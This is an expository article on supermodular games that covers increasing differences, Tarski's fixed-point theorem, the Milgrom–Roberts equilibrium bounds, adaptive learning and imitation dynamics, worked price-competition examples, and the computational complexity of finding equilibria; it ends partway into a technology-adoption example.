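# Supermodular games: what increasing differences guarantee about equilibrium, and where the guarantee ends for imitators and agents without utility functions

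## Ordered actions, payoffs and rules for changing one's mind

Supermodular games are models in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In these games, the more others do of something, the more each player gains by doing more of it. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) gives examples that include models of price setting by rival firms, technology adoption, bank runs and arms races. Every supermodular game has at least one outcome where no player would gain by changing only their own action. Under many ways of learning from experience, players end up between the lowest and highest of these outcomes.

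These results apply to players who respond to their own payoffs. Many firms and people instead copy whoever seems to be doing best, or join in once enough others have. How much of the guarantee holds for them is a separate question, and answering it requires defining a few terms.

### A game in one table

A game has a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player, which is a number assigned to every combination of the players' actions. The number may represent money or anything else the player wants more of.

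Two traders, Ada and Ben, can each stay at home or search for a trading partner. Searching costs 1. A match is worth 3 to each of them and happens only if both search. This is a simplified version of a search model by the economist Peter Diamond, a standard example in the field. Ada's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben stays home (0) | Ben searches (1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada stays home (0)** | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
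| **Ada searches (1)** | −1, 0 | 2, 2 |

A best response is an action that maximises a player's own payoff given what the others do. If Ben stays home, Ada's best response is to stay home too, which gives her 0 instead of −1, and if he searches, her best response is to search, which gives her 2 instead of 0. A pure Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else, where "pure" means that no player chooses at random. Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) introduced the equilibrium concept. The table has two pure Nash equilibria, one in which both traders stay home and one in which both search, and both traders prefer the one in which they search.

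Some games have no pure equilibrium. Suppose Ada and Ben each choose between the same two actions, and Ada wants to match Ben while Ben wants to do the opposite of Ada. In each of the four possible outcomes, one of them would rather switch. We therefore can't assume that a game has a pure equilibrium, but we can prove that supermodular games do.

### Putting actions in order

"Doing more" only makes sense if actions are ordered. The order is obvious when actions are single numbers, but less so when an action has several parts or when we compare states of a whole group, where a state is the list of what everybody is currently doing.

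Actions are usually compared using a partial order, which is a relation ≥ with three properties: x ≥ x for every x; if x ≥ y and y ≥ x, then x = y; and if x ≥ y and y ≥ z, then x ≥ z. For pairs of numbers, one pair is ≥ another when each of its entries is at least as large as the corresponding entry of the other. So (3, 5) ≥ (2, 4), but (2, 5) and (3, 4) can't be compared because each is larger in one entry, which is why the order is only partial.

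Two elements may share a lower bound and an upper bound even when neither ranks above the other. The meet of x and y, written x∧y, is the largest element that lies below both. The join, x∨y, is the smallest element that lies above both. For pairs of numbers, the meet takes the smaller number in each position and the join takes the larger, so the meet of (2, 5) and (3, 4) is (2, 4) and their join is (3, 5).

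A lattice is a partially ordered set that contains a meet and a join for every two elements. The set of all pairs of numbers is a lattice. The set of ways to divide at most one hour between two tasks is not, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both feasible but anything above both takes at least two hours. Such constraints are common in economics, and Yildiz (2010) points out in *14.126 Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games* that they considerably limit where the method applies. With three or more goods, a consumer's budget set is not a lattice under the usual order or its reverse.

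In a complete lattice, every non-empty subset, finite or infinite, has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound in the lattice. The numbers from 0 to 1 form a complete lattice only if both endpoints are included, because otherwise the whole set lacks a top or a bottom. Any finite lattice is complete. A complete lattice can have gaps, so the definition allows for a firm that can build only whole factories.

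### Supermodularity and increasing differences

A function f on a lattice is supermodular if, for all x and y,

f(x) + f(y) ≤ f(x∧y) + f(x∨y).

Yildiz gives a four-cell example that is easy to check by hand:

| | Second entry 0 | Second entry 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First entry 0** | 0 | 1 |
| **First entry 1** | 1 | 3 |

When x ≥ y, the meet is y and the join is x, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. The only pair of cells that is not ordered is (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their values add up to 2, and the values of their meet (0, 0) and join (1, 1) add up to 3, so the function is supermodular.

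A function f(x, y) has increasing differences if, whenever x is above x′, the gain f(x, y) − f(x′, y) does not fall as y rises. In the table, raising the first entry from 0 to 1 adds 1 when the second entry is 0 and 2 when it is 1, so the condition holds. In a larger table, comparing neighbouring rows across neighbouring columns is enough, because the gain from a larger step is the sum of the gains from single steps. In the search game, the gain from searching rises from −1 when the other trader stays home to 2 when the other trader searches.

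For a function of two numbers, supermodularity and increasing differences are the same inequality, arranged differently. In a game, supermodularity applies to the parts of one player's action, such as a firm's price and advertising budget, and requires that raising one part does not make raising another less worthwhile. Increasing differences applies the same requirement between a player's action and the other players' actions. If every player picks a single number, supermodularity in own actions holds automatically because any two numbers can be ranked, so only increasing differences needs checking.

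A supermodular game is one in which each player's action set is a complete lattice and each player's payoff is supermodular in the player's own action, has increasing differences between that action and the other players' actions, and meets mild continuity conditions. The continuity conditions ensure, among other things, that a best response exists, so a player can't keep getting closer to the highest payoff without being able to reach it.

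For smooth payoffs on intervals, Milgrom and Roberts use a quick derivative test from the operations researcher Donald Topkis. The cross-partial derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y measures how the marginal gain from x changes as y rises. The game is supermodular if, in each player's payoff, the cross-partials between any of that player's variables and every other variable, whether the player's own or someone else's, are non-negative. The second derivative in a single variable can have any sign, so a payoff may have several peaks.

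Ada now chooses an effort a between 0 and 1, Ben chooses an effort b, and Ada's payoff is v·a·g(b) − a²/2, where v is the value of a match and g rises with Ben's effort. Her marginal gain from effort is v·g(b) − a. Its derivative with respect to b is v·g′(b), which is never negative, and the same holds for Ben, so the game has increasing differences. A game between two firms that choose quantities and earn q₁(100 − q₁ − q₂) and q₂(100 − q₁ − q₂) does not, since the cross-partial of each payoff is −1, so the more one firm produces, the less the other gains from producing an additional unit.

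The failure depends on how the actions are ordered. If low output counts as the "high" action for one of the two firms, the sign flips and the game becomes supermodular. Yildiz (2024), in *Supermodular Games*, notes that this reversal doesn't work with more than two firms. Among three firms, at least two must have their actions ordered in the same direction, and the sign between those two stays negative. The choice of variable also matters. Milgrom and Roberts found their arms race supermodular when they ordered strategies by the stock of weapons in each period, but not when they ordered them by new investment.

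Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, accept that an analyst who already knows the equilibria could find an order that turns most games into games with strategic complementarities, but they add that this insight is of little practical use. Complementarity predicts little if the analyst is free to pick the order. The order has to come from the situation, as it does with prices or hours of work.

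The results can still hold for a game that fails the test. Taking the square root of every number in the four-cell table makes the outer cells add up to about 1.73, while the middle ones still add up to 2, so the game is no longer supermodular. But the ranking of the cells does not change, and best responses depend only on rankings. Milgrom and Roberts therefore extend their results to games that pass only after a change of scale, such as a patent race that becomes supermodular when its payoffs are replaced by their logarithms.

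### What an agent earns and how it revises

All of this concerns payoffs, which specify what an agent earns but not how it revises its action. An update rule maps the current state of the whole group to the action an agent will take when it next revises. The rule need not come from a payoff.

One such rule is best response, in which an agent takes the others' actions as fixed and chooses the action that would earn it the most. The economist Antoine Augustin Cournot used it in 1838 to study competing firms. Milgrom and Roberts find it unsatisfying as an account of learning, because each player expects the others to repeat their last move and may keep making the same mistake without noticing.

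An imitator compares the payoffs of different agents. Under imitate-the-best, an agent takes the action of whoever earned the most among those it observes, including itself. It needs to know what others did and what they earned, but not what payoff an untried action would bring. A threshold follower takes up an action once a certain number of others have done so, and may not compare payoffs at all.

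These rules can lead to different actions from the same payoff table. Suppose Ada is searching and Ben is at home, so that she earns −1 and he earns 0. If Ben is a best responder, he sees that searching would now earn him 2, and he goes out. If he is an imitator, he sees that the only person searching is doing worse than he is, and he stays in. If his rule is to search whenever at least one other person does, he also goes out, but without looking at payoffs.

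A rest point is a state in which every agent's rule returns the action the agent is already taking. Under best response, the rest points are the pure Nash equilibria, but under imitation a rest point may not be an equilibrium. If the four-cell table gives the payoff of each of two players, both earn 0 when both play action 0. Either would earn 1 by moving up alone, and a best responder would do so. Two imitators would stay at 0 because neither sees the other playing a different action.

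A rule is monotone if raising anyone's action never lowers the action the rule selects. The threshold rule is monotone by construction. Best response is monotone in the search game, where Ada's best response to home is home and to search is search. Imitation is not guaranteed to be monotone, because changing one person's action changes everyone's payoffs and therefore who looks worth copying.

Predicting where a group will end up also requires specifying the activation order, which is whether agents revise all at once, one by one in a fixed order, or one by one at random. The order doesn't affect the rest points, because nobody at a rest point would move whenever their turn came, but it can determine which rest point the group reaches. For example, Ada again starts out searching and Ben starts at home, and both are best responders. If Ada revises first, she goes home and both stay there.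 If Ben revises first, he goes out and both keep searching. If they revise together, they swap places.

### Two steps from payoffs to equilibrium

The argument for equilibrium in supermodular games has two parts.

1. The monotonicity step: increasing differences, together with supermodularity in own action, make best responses monotone. If others' higher actions make a higher action of one's own more worthwhile, the best choice does not go down when they go up. Where several actions tie for best, the claim applies to the largest of them and to the smallest.
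2. The fixed-point step: a monotone map from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point, that is, an element that the map leaves unchanged. Collecting all the players' best responses into one list gives a map from states of the group to states of the group, and a fixed point of that map is a pure Nash equilibrium.

Payoffs enter only in the monotonicity step. The fixed-point step needs a complete lattice and a monotone map, but the map need not come from payoffs, so a group of threshold followers without payoffs can still have a guaranteed rest point. Imitators have rest points because once they all take the same action, they have no other action to copy. Such a state need not be a Nash equilibrium, even in a game whose payoffs pass every test above. Neither step establishes whether a group that starts elsewhere will reach a rest point, as Ada and Ben's swap suggests.

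The fixed-point step came first. Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proved the fixed-point theorem for every complete lattice and showed that the fixed points themselves form a complete lattice, so there is always a lowest and a highest one. He had found the theorem in 1939 by generalising a result about families of sets that he and Bronisław Knaster had proved in 1927. Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, traces the idea of complementarity back to Francis Edgeworth in 1881. The monotonicity step came from Topkis, who in *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice* (1978) gave general conditions under which the best solution to a problem rises with a parameter. (A function is submodular when its negative is supermodular, so minimising one is the same as maximising the other.) A year later Topkis applied the idea to games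 and obtained pure equilibria, including a largest and a smallest.

Economists picked this up in the following decade. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985) introduced the term "strategic complements" for cases where more aggressive play by one firm raises its competitors' marginal profit from playing aggressively too. In the same year, Xavier Vives defined a class of games by their increasing best responses, in effect assuming the result of the monotonicity step. His *Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities* (1990) showed that such games always have an equilibrium and that the set of equilibria has an order structure. This result does not need the usual assumption that payoffs are quasiconcave, which for a single-number action means roughly that they have one peak. Also in 1990, Milgrom and Roberts extended the argument beyond equilibrium to players who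 are still learning.

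## Price competition: existence, bounds and convergence

Two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to produce, and each sets a price between 0 and 6. Firm 1 sells 12 − 2p₁ + p₂ units when it charges p₁ and its rival charges p₂, and firm 2 sells 12 − 2p₂ + p₁. When a firm raises its price by 1, it loses two sales and its rival gains one, so the products are substitutes. This is Bertrand competition with differentiated products. Milgrom and Roberts credit Topkis with showing in 1979 that such a game is supermodular if the products are substitutes and demand and costs are linear.

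Firm 1's profit is p₁(12 − 2p₁ + p₂). Its derivative with respect to p₁ is 12 − 4p₁ + p₂, which rises by 1 for each unit increase in p₂, so the cross-partial is 1 and the game has increasing differences. Raising p₁ from 3 to 4 lowers firm 1's profit from 18 to 16 if firm 2 charges 0, but raises it from 36 to 40 if firm 2 charges 6.

Profit peaks where the derivative is zero, so firm 1's best response is 3 + p₂/4 and firm 2's is 3 + p₁/4. Both firms play a best response only at (4, 4), where each earns 32. The table shows how the common price changes when both firms revise together, starting once from the lowest prices and once from the highest.

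| Round | Both start at 0 | Both start at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 4.125 |
| 3 | 3.9375 | 4.03125 |

Prices rise every round in one column and fall in the other, and each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance to 4. Other starting points lead to prices between the two columns. If firm 1 starts at 0 and firm 2 at 6, they move to (4.5, 3) and then to (3.75, 4.125), both within the bounds for those rounds. In every supermodular game, the sequences from the bottom and the top lead to equilibria, and they bound the play of many kinds of learners. The proof starts with the best response.

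### Why best responses rise

In the example we can read off from the formula that the best response rises with the rival's price. Topkis's monotonicity theorem needs only increasing differences. Let f(x, y) be a player's payoff, where x is the player's own action, a single number, and y stands for the others' actions. Take y above y′, and let x be a best response to y and x′ a best response to y′. Suppose that x is below x′, so that the player does less when the others do more. Since x′ is best against y′, the gain from playing x′ instead of x is not negative there, and increasing differences prevents this gain from falling as y′ rises to y:

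f(x′, y) − f(x, y) ≥ f(x′, y′) − f(x, y′) ≥ 0.

But x is best against y, so the left-hand side can't be positive. Both differences must therefore be zero, so x and x′ tie against both y and y′. This means a best response can fall when the others' actions rise only if the player breaks ties differently. The largest and smallest best responses never fall.

A firm can have more than one best response. If the two firms can charge only whole numbers, prices of 4 and 5 both earn 40 when the rival charges 6, so the smallest best response is 4 and the largest is 5.

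When actions have several parts, x and x′ may not be comparable, so the proof uses their meet and join. Yildiz's *Supermodularity* gives a short version. Since x is a best response to y, it does at least as well against y as x∨x′ does. Likewise, x′ does at least as well against y′ as x∧x′ does. If either comparison were strict, adding the two would contradict the supermodularity of f. So x∨x′ is also a best response to y, and x∧x′ is also a best response to y′.

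### The largest fixed point

By Tarski's theorem, a monotone map from a complete lattice to itself has a largest fixed point, and the proof takes a few lines.

Let A be the set of all x with x ≤ f(x). It contains the bottom of the lattice, so it isn't empty, and it has a least upper bound a because the lattice is complete. Every x in A satisfies x ≤ a, so x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(a) by monotonicity. So f(a) is an upper bound of A, and a ≤ f(a) because a is the least one. Applying f to both sides gives f(a) ≤ f(f(a)), so f(a) is in A and f(a) ≤ a. Therefore f(a) = a. Every fixed point is in A, so a is the largest. The same argument with the order reversed gives the smallest fixed point.

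In a game, f maps each state to the players' largest best responses. At any equilibrium, each player's action is at most their largest best response, so every equilibrium belongs to A and a is the largest equilibrium. In the price game, A contains the price pairs at which neither firm wants to charge less. It includes (0, 0) and (3, 3) but not (5, 5), and its least upper bound is (4, 4).

### Eliminating prices that no firm should charge

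Milgrom and Roberts reach the extreme equilibria by a different method, which also restricts what players do outside equilibrium. They define a supermodular game by four conditions. A1 requires each player's action set to be a complete lattice. A2 requires the payoff to have a finite upper bound and to be continuous in the others' actions along every rising or falling chain of those actions. Along such a chain of the player's own actions, A2 allows the payoff to jump up at the limit but not down. A3 requires the payoff to be supermodular in the player's own action, and A4 requires it to have increasing differences between that action and the others' actions.

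One action strongly dominates another if it earns more against everything the others might still do. In the price game, a price of 3 strongly dominates a price of 2 because it earns 2 + p₂ more whatever the rival charges. Similarly, 4.5 strongly dominates 5. Every price below 3 or above 4.5 is eliminated in this way. Once both firms know this about each other, they can repeat the argument with the rival's price between 3 and 4.5. The second round leaves prices from 3.75 to 4.125, and the third leaves those from 3.9375 to 4.03125, as shown in the table.

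Lemma 1 in Milgrom and Roberts shows that this is no coincidence. Suppose the others' actions lie between a lowest state z and a highest state z̄. Then every undominated action lies between the player's smallest best response to z and largest best response to z̄. To prove the upper bound, let b be the largest best response to z̄, and take an action c that is not below or equal to b. For any x between z and z̄,

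f(c, x) − f(b∧c, x) ≤ f(c, z̄) − f(b∧c, z̄) ≤ f(b∨c, z̄) − f(b, z̄) < 0.

The first inequality follows from A4, because moving up from b∧c to c is most attractive when the others are at their highest. The second follows from A3. For prices it is an equality, because b∧c is b and b∨c is c. The last holds because b∨c is above b, the largest best response, and so is not a best response. Hence b∧c gives a higher payoff than c against everything in the range, and the player can discard c. The lower bound follows in the same way.

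Their Theorem 5 applies the lemma repeatedly. It starts with the top and bottom of the whole action space as bounds, then in each round replaces the upper bound with the largest best response to it and the lower bound with the smallest best response to it. The upper bounds fall and the lower bounds rise, so by A1 both sequences have limits. Serially undominated actions, which survive every round of eliminating dominated actions, lie between these limits.

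The last step uses A2 to show that the limits are equilibria. Suppose some player could gain at the upper limit by switching to an action x. By continuity, x would also beat the player's next bound at some finite round. This is impossible because that next bound is a best response to the current one. The upper limit is therefore a pure Nash equilibrium, and so is the lower one. Equilibrium actions always survive elimination, so these limits are the largest and smallest equilibria as well as the largest and smallest serially undominated states.

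This argument requires continuity in the others' actions, whereas one based on Tarski's theorem requires only that extreme best responses exist and are monotone. But the continuity-based argument bounds much more than the pure equilibria. It also covers mixed equilibria, where players randomise; correlated equilibria, where they condition their actions on a shared signal; and rationalizable play, where each player best responds to a belief they can defend by reasoning about the others. All three assign positive probability only to serially undominated actions, so they have the same upper and lower bounds.

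The bounds are more useful in some games than in others. They meet at 4 in the price game, but Milgrom and Roberts point out that in some games the lowest and highest possible states are both equilibria, so the theorem rules nothing out.

### Firms that learn from past prices

To eliminate dominated prices, a firm must know its rival's profit function and trust the rival's reasoning. Firms that only watch past prices can reach the same prices. Milgrom and Roberts define a broad class of learning processes, called adaptive dynamics, by a condition they label A6. It requires that for every date T there is a later date T′ after which every action lies within the range of undominated responses to what players have done since T. Players may therefore respond to old behaviour for a while, but must eventually disregard it.

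The condition is weak because "what players have done" includes every action between each player's lowest and highest past actions. In an example with three firms, firms 2 and 3 have charged (2, 5) on one occasion and (3, 4) on another. Firm 1 may then expect any price from 2 to 3 from firm 2 and any price from 4 to 5 from firm 3, including combinations it has never seen.

By Theorem 8, for each round k of the elimination process, there is a date after which play stays within the bounds for that round. The proof is by induction. For k = 0, the bounds are the lowest and highest states, so there is nothing to show. Suppose play stays within the bounds for round k − 1 from some date T on. By A6, there is a later date after which all actions lie within the range of undominated responses to play since T. By Lemma 1, this range lies within the bounds for round k. In the price game, once prices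 stay between 3 and 4.5, the firms eventually respond only to prices in that interval, and their own prices then stay between 3.75 and 4.125.

Therefore, in a game with finitely many actions, play eventually stays between the smallest and largest equilibria. With infinitely many actions, it may only approach that range. Play need not settle within the range, and best responders can cycle if there are several equilibria.

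The class includes best response, whether the firms revise together, in turn or at random, provided that neither stops revising permanently. It also includes fictitious play, a rule George Brown introduced in 1951, in which players treat the frequencies of past actions as probabilities. Because profit in the price game is linear in the rival's price, a fictitious player responds to the rival's average past price. Two such firms that start at 0 charge 3, then 3.375, then about 3.53. Their prices rise more slowly than under best response because the initial 0 stays in the average, but its weight shrinks towards zero. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle forever in other games.

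The theorem also covers Bayesian learners, who start with beliefs about their rivals and update them by the rules of probability. Players who keep experimenting violate A6 whenever they try something at random, but Milgrom and Roberts note that the theorem still applies to the dates on which nobody experiments. So players who try out actions and mostly choose the one that has done best on average don't need to know their rivals' payoffs, or even how many rivals they have, for the theorem to apply. It doesn't cover firms that copy the more profitable firm, because two such firms that both charge 2 will keep charging 2, although 3 strongly dominates it.

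The bounds in Theorem 8 are the same for every starting point. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (Neary, 2026) finds tighter bounds for players who best respond one at a time. The paper mostly covers games with two actions per player and unique best responses. If, from a given state, only players who want to move down revise until none are left, and then only those who want to move up, the group ends at the lowest equilibrium it can reach from that state. The opposite order gives the highest. As players revise, these two equilibria can only move closer together.

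In the search game between Ada and Ben, if only Ada is searching at the start, the first procedure ends with both staying home and the second with both searching. If both start at home, the two procedures lead to the same outcome. Neary also uses one-directional moves to combine equilibria. The action-by-action meet of two equilibria need not be an equilibrium, but letting players move down from it leads to the highest equilibrium below both.

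### What follows when there is only one equilibrium

If a supermodular game has a single pure equilibrium, the upper and lower bounds meet there. The game is then dominance solvable, so repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated actions leaves one action per player. The equilibrium is also globally stable, which means every adaptive process converges to it from every starting point. The game has no other equilibria, mixed or correlated.

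Uniqueness is often easy to check. In a symmetric game the largest and smallest equilibria are both symmetric, so it is enough to show that only one symmetric equilibrium exists. For the two firms, a symmetric equilibrium must satisfy p = 3 + p/4, whose only solution is p = 4.

For firms that differ, Milgrom and Roberts compare how a firm's marginal profit responds to its own price with how it responds to the others' prices. In the price game, raising all prices by one unit changes a firm's marginal profit by −4 + 1 = −3. Suppose that every firm's marginal profit falls when all prices rise equally, but that there are two equilibria. Then there are a largest and a smallest equilibrium, and we look at the firm whose price differs most between them. From the smaller to the larger, its own price rises at least as much as any other, so its marginal profit must fall. But it chose a higher price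 in the larger equilibrium, so its marginal profit must be at least zero there and at most zero in the smaller one. This is a contradiction, so there is only one equilibrium.

### Higher costs and higher profits

Theorem 6 describes how equilibria change with a parameter t outside the players' control, such as a cost or a tax. If t has increasing differences with each player's own action, meaning that a higher t never reduces the gain from raising that action, then the largest and smallest equilibria rise or stay the same as t increases.

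The proof uses the set A from Tarski's theorem, which contains every state x with x ≤ f(x). A higher t raises each player's largest best response, so A keeps all its states and may gain new ones. Its least upper bound, the largest equilibrium, therefore can't fall.

Suppose firm 1's unit cost rises to 1.5. Its best response rises by 0.75 to 3.75 + p₂/4, while firm 2's remains 3 + p₁/4. The new equilibrium is (4.8, 4.2). Firm 2 charges more although its costs haven't changed, and this leads firm 1 to raise its price by 0.8 instead of 0.75.

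When there are several equilibria, those between the lowest and the highest can fall as the parameter rises. Vives and Vravosinos describe a result by Federico Echenique that limits how much this matters. An equilibrium that varies continuously with the parameter but does not rise with it is unstable. If players start at any equilibrium and the parameter rises, best responses take them to a new equilibrium that is at least as high.

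Theorem 7 ranks equilibria by payoff under an additional assumption. If a player taking the lowest possible action never loses when the others raise theirs, that player earns at least as much in a higher equilibrium as in a lower one. By increasing differences, the others' increase doesn't hurt at the player's action in the lower equilibrium either, and switching to the action in the higher equilibrium can't lower the payoff. If the assumption holds for every player, all of them prefer the largest equilibrium. If a higher action by others helps some players and hurts the rest, the largest equilibrium is best for the first group and worst for the second.

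Even in the best equilibrium, firms can earn less than they would if they all charged more. At prices (4, 4) each firm earns 32, but at (6, 6) each would earn 36. Each firm ignores the sales that its own price increase brings to the other.

### Games that qualify only after a change of scale or order

Since payoffs may have several peaks, best responses can jump. We could subtract any continuous function of firm 1's price from its profit, for example an advertising bill that rises and falls with the price, and the cross-partial would remain 1. As the rival's price rises, firm 1's best response might then jump from one peak to another, but only upward. Proofs of equilibrium based on continuous best responses usually exclude such jumps, but here an equilibrium exists even with them.

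The cross-partial condition is more restrictive. In the logit model of demand, each buyer picks one of several products with probabilities that depend on the products' prices. When a rival raises its price, a firm gains customers and so has more of them to lose if it raises its own. If the firm has less than half the market and a high profit margin, the second effect can be larger. The rival's increase then makes raising the firm's own price less attractive, so its profit function does not satisfy the condition.

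Taking logarithms solves the problem, as it does for the patent race. A firm with price p, unit cost c and sales D has log profit log(p − c) + log D. Only the second term depends on rivals' prices. Let s be the firm's market share and β > 0 the buyers' sensitivity to price. In the logit model, the slope of log D in the firm's own price is −β(1 − s). A rival's price increase raises s, which brings this slope closer to zero, so the cross-partial is positive. Log profit also has increasing differences when demand has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), and for any demand function whose price elasticity doesn't rise when rivals charge more. Milgrom and Roberts use the uniqueness argument above to show that logit and CES price games have a single equilibrium.

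A game can also have rising best responses without passing either test. Vives and Vravosinos give the example of multiproduct firms facing logit demand. A firm's profit is neither supermodular nor log-supermodular in its own prices, but the firm still raises its prices when rivals raise theirs, and there is only one equilibrium. They also cite a 2019 study of Belgian manufacturing by Mary Amiti and colleagues, which found that large firms responded strongly to competitors' prices while small firms didn't respond at all. The lack of response is still consistent with the theory, which rules out only a price cut in response to a rival's increase.

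When firms choose quantities instead of prices, as in Cournot's model, a firm's best response usually falls as its rival's output rises. With profits of q₁(100 − q₁ − q₂) and q₂(100 − q₁ − q₂), each firm's best response is 50 minus half the other's output. Reversing the order on firm 2's output makes the game supermodular, with (0, 100) as the lowest strategy profile. From there, simultaneous best responses lead to (0, 50), then (25, 50), then (25, 37.5). Firm 1's output never falls and firm 2's never rises, and both converge to the only equilibrium, where each firm produces 33⅓.

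With three firms, no such reversal works, and the conclusions fail as well. Each firm's best response is now 50 minus half the combined output of the other two, and the only equilibrium is 25 each. If all three start at 0 and revise together, they move to 50, then back to 0, and keep alternating. Elimination stops after one round because every output from 0 to 50 is a best response to something the others might still do. The equilibrium exists for other reasons. Vives and Vravosinos report that one exists whenever payoffs depend only on a player's own action and the sum of all actions, and best responses are continuous and fall as the others' total rises. It is unique if best responses fall by less than one unit for each unit increase in that total.

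### Conditions on rankings alone

In 1994 Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon replaced A3 and A4 with conditions that are unaffected by any strictly increasing transformation of payoffs, so no one has to think of trying a logarithm. The single-crossing property replaces increasing differences. It requires that if a higher action is at least as good as a lower one against some actions of the others, it remains at least as good when the others' actions rise, and if it was strictly better, it remains strictly better. The gain from the higher action may shrink, but a positive gain must stay positive. Quasi-supermodularity replaces supermodularity. It requires that if x is at least as good as x∧y, then x∨y is at least as good as y, and likewise for "strictly better".

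These conditions still make best responses monotone, but they are harder to work with. Vives and Vravosinos note that the conditions have no derivative test and that the sum of two payoffs that satisfy them may not. This matters under uncertainty because an expected payoff is a weighted sum of payoffs.

Sobel (2019), in *Iterated weak dominance and interval-dominance supermodular games*, weakens A4 further by applying the single-crossing requirement only when the higher action is at least as good as every action between it and the lower one. The proof of Theorem 5 needs almost no change, because Lemma 1 uses A4 only to extend a comparison from the others' extreme actions to the rest of the range. Sobel considers this a small extension and knows of no economic application where it provides new insight.

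His other extension makes a larger difference. An action weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. In the following game, the row player's payoff comes first, and "up" and "left" are the high actions.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Strong dominance eliminates nothing here, and the bounds are the equilibria (down, right) and (up, left). But middle weakly dominates down. Once down is eliminated, left is better than right for the column player, and up is then best for the row player, so only (up, left) remains. Sobel shows that for finite games in his class, eliminating weakly dominated actions from the two ends of the range also leaves bounds that are pure equilibria, and these bounds can be much closer together.

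The lattice requirement is not essential either. *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2019) allows two elements to have several minimal upper bounds instead of one join, and several maximal lower bounds instead of one meet. Its main example is lotteries. Under the usual order, one lottery is above another if it gives at least as high an expected value for every increasing function. Suppose lottery A gives (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal chances, and lottery B gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chances. A lottery with equal chances of (0, 0) and (1, 0) lies below both A and B, and so does one with equal chances of (0, 0) and (0, 1). Neither of these is above the other, and no lottery higher than either one lies below both A and B, so A and B have no meet.

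Che and colleagues prove a version of Tarski's theorem for such sets, provided they have a largest and a smallest element and every chain has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. They use it to show that mixed equilibria lie between the extreme pure ones even if payoffs aren't continuous. Their framework also covers price competition between firms that sell identical products, where the firm with the lowest price takes the whole market and profit jumps when a firm undercuts its rival. It doesn't cover the worker who divides an hour between two tasks, because the set of possible divisions has no largest element.

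### How long it takes to find an equilibrium

The two firms get within 0.1 of equilibrium in three rounds because each changes its price by only a quarter of the change in the other's. With other monotone best responses, prices can rise by just one cent per round. Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria*, study games in which the players choose d numbers in total, each from N possible values. Starting from the lowest values and repeatedly applying best responses reaches an equilibrium in at most d(N − 1) rounds, and can take that many.

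A central planner who can ask for best responses at any state can find an equilibrium faster by binary search. The planner starts with a middle price for firm 2, finds firm 1's best response to it, and then finds firm 2's best response to that. If the result is higher than the starting price, there is an equilibrium above that price; otherwise there is one at or below it. The planner then repeats the test in that half of the range. With prices from 0 to 6 in one-cent steps, this takes about ten rounds. To search over d numbers with N possible values each, the planner nests one such search inside another, and the work grows like (log N)^d.

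This method finds an equilibrium, but not necessarily the largest or smallest, which are the ones the theory describes best. Etessami and colleagues prove that finding those is NP-hard even for two players who each choose a single number. A fast method for finding them would therefore also solve many problems that computer scientists believe are intractable.

They also show that finding any equilibrium is as hard as finding a fixed point of an arbitrary monotone map f. Let player 1 choose x and player 2 choose y, with payoffs −(x − y)² and −(f(x) − y)². Player 1 wants to match player 2, and player 2 wants to play f(x), so in equilibrium x = y = f(x). Both payoffs satisfy A3 and A4. Results on Tarski's theorem therefore apply directly to supermodular games.

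For two numbers, finding a fixed point of a general monotone map takes on the order of (log N)² evaluations of the map, and each additional number seemed likely to add another factor of log N. *The Mystery Deepens* (2026) recounts the surprise when John Fearnley and colleagues found that three numbers need no higher power than two. The same is true of four. *Dimension Amplification for Tarski Fixed-Point Query Lower Bounds* (Liu and Wang, 2026) then showed that nine numbers require at least (log N)³ evaluations, and that no fixed power is enough for all d. *The Six-Dimensional Tarski Problem is Ω(log³ n)-Hard* (Zólomy, 2026) proved that six numbers already require the third power. *Bootstrapping Classical and Quantum Query Lower Bounds for Finding Tarski Fixed Points* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power also grows for quantum computers.

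Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries*, showed that the power grows roughly with the logarithm of d, not with d itself, although their method also multiplies the number of evaluations by 5^d. With 16 numbers, the power is 4, down from 6 under the best earlier method.

These results count the evaluations an algorithm makes of a map whose formula it cannot see. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026) show in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* that, even given the formula for every player's best response, no general algorithm finds a fixed point in polynomial time if any one of several standard assumptions in cryptography and complexity theory is true.

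The lower bounds of Liu and Wang, and those of Chen and colleagues, hold even for maps with a single fixed point. In the corresponding games, Theorem 8 guarantees that every adaptive process converges to the equilibrium, but it does not bound how long this takes. No rule that uses only best-response information can be fast in all of these games.

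## Choosing a common technology: several equilibria, and best responses that can cycle

The price game has one equilibrium, and every adaptive process leads to it. Games in which firms choose a technology usually have several. Milgrom and Roberts count them among supermodular games because the return to adopting an interface standard often rises as other manufacturers adopt it. For the same reason, a firm may lose by adopting a better standard alone, so a market can stay with either standard. Firms may also disagree about which equilibrium is best, since the one with the most adopters is best for firms that the old technology served badly and worst for those it served well.

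Suppose two firms each choose between an old standard, A, and a new one, B. Each earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Let B be the higher action. A firm's gain from using B instead of A is −1 when the other firm uses A and 1 when the other firm uses B, so the game has increasing differences. Both (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria.

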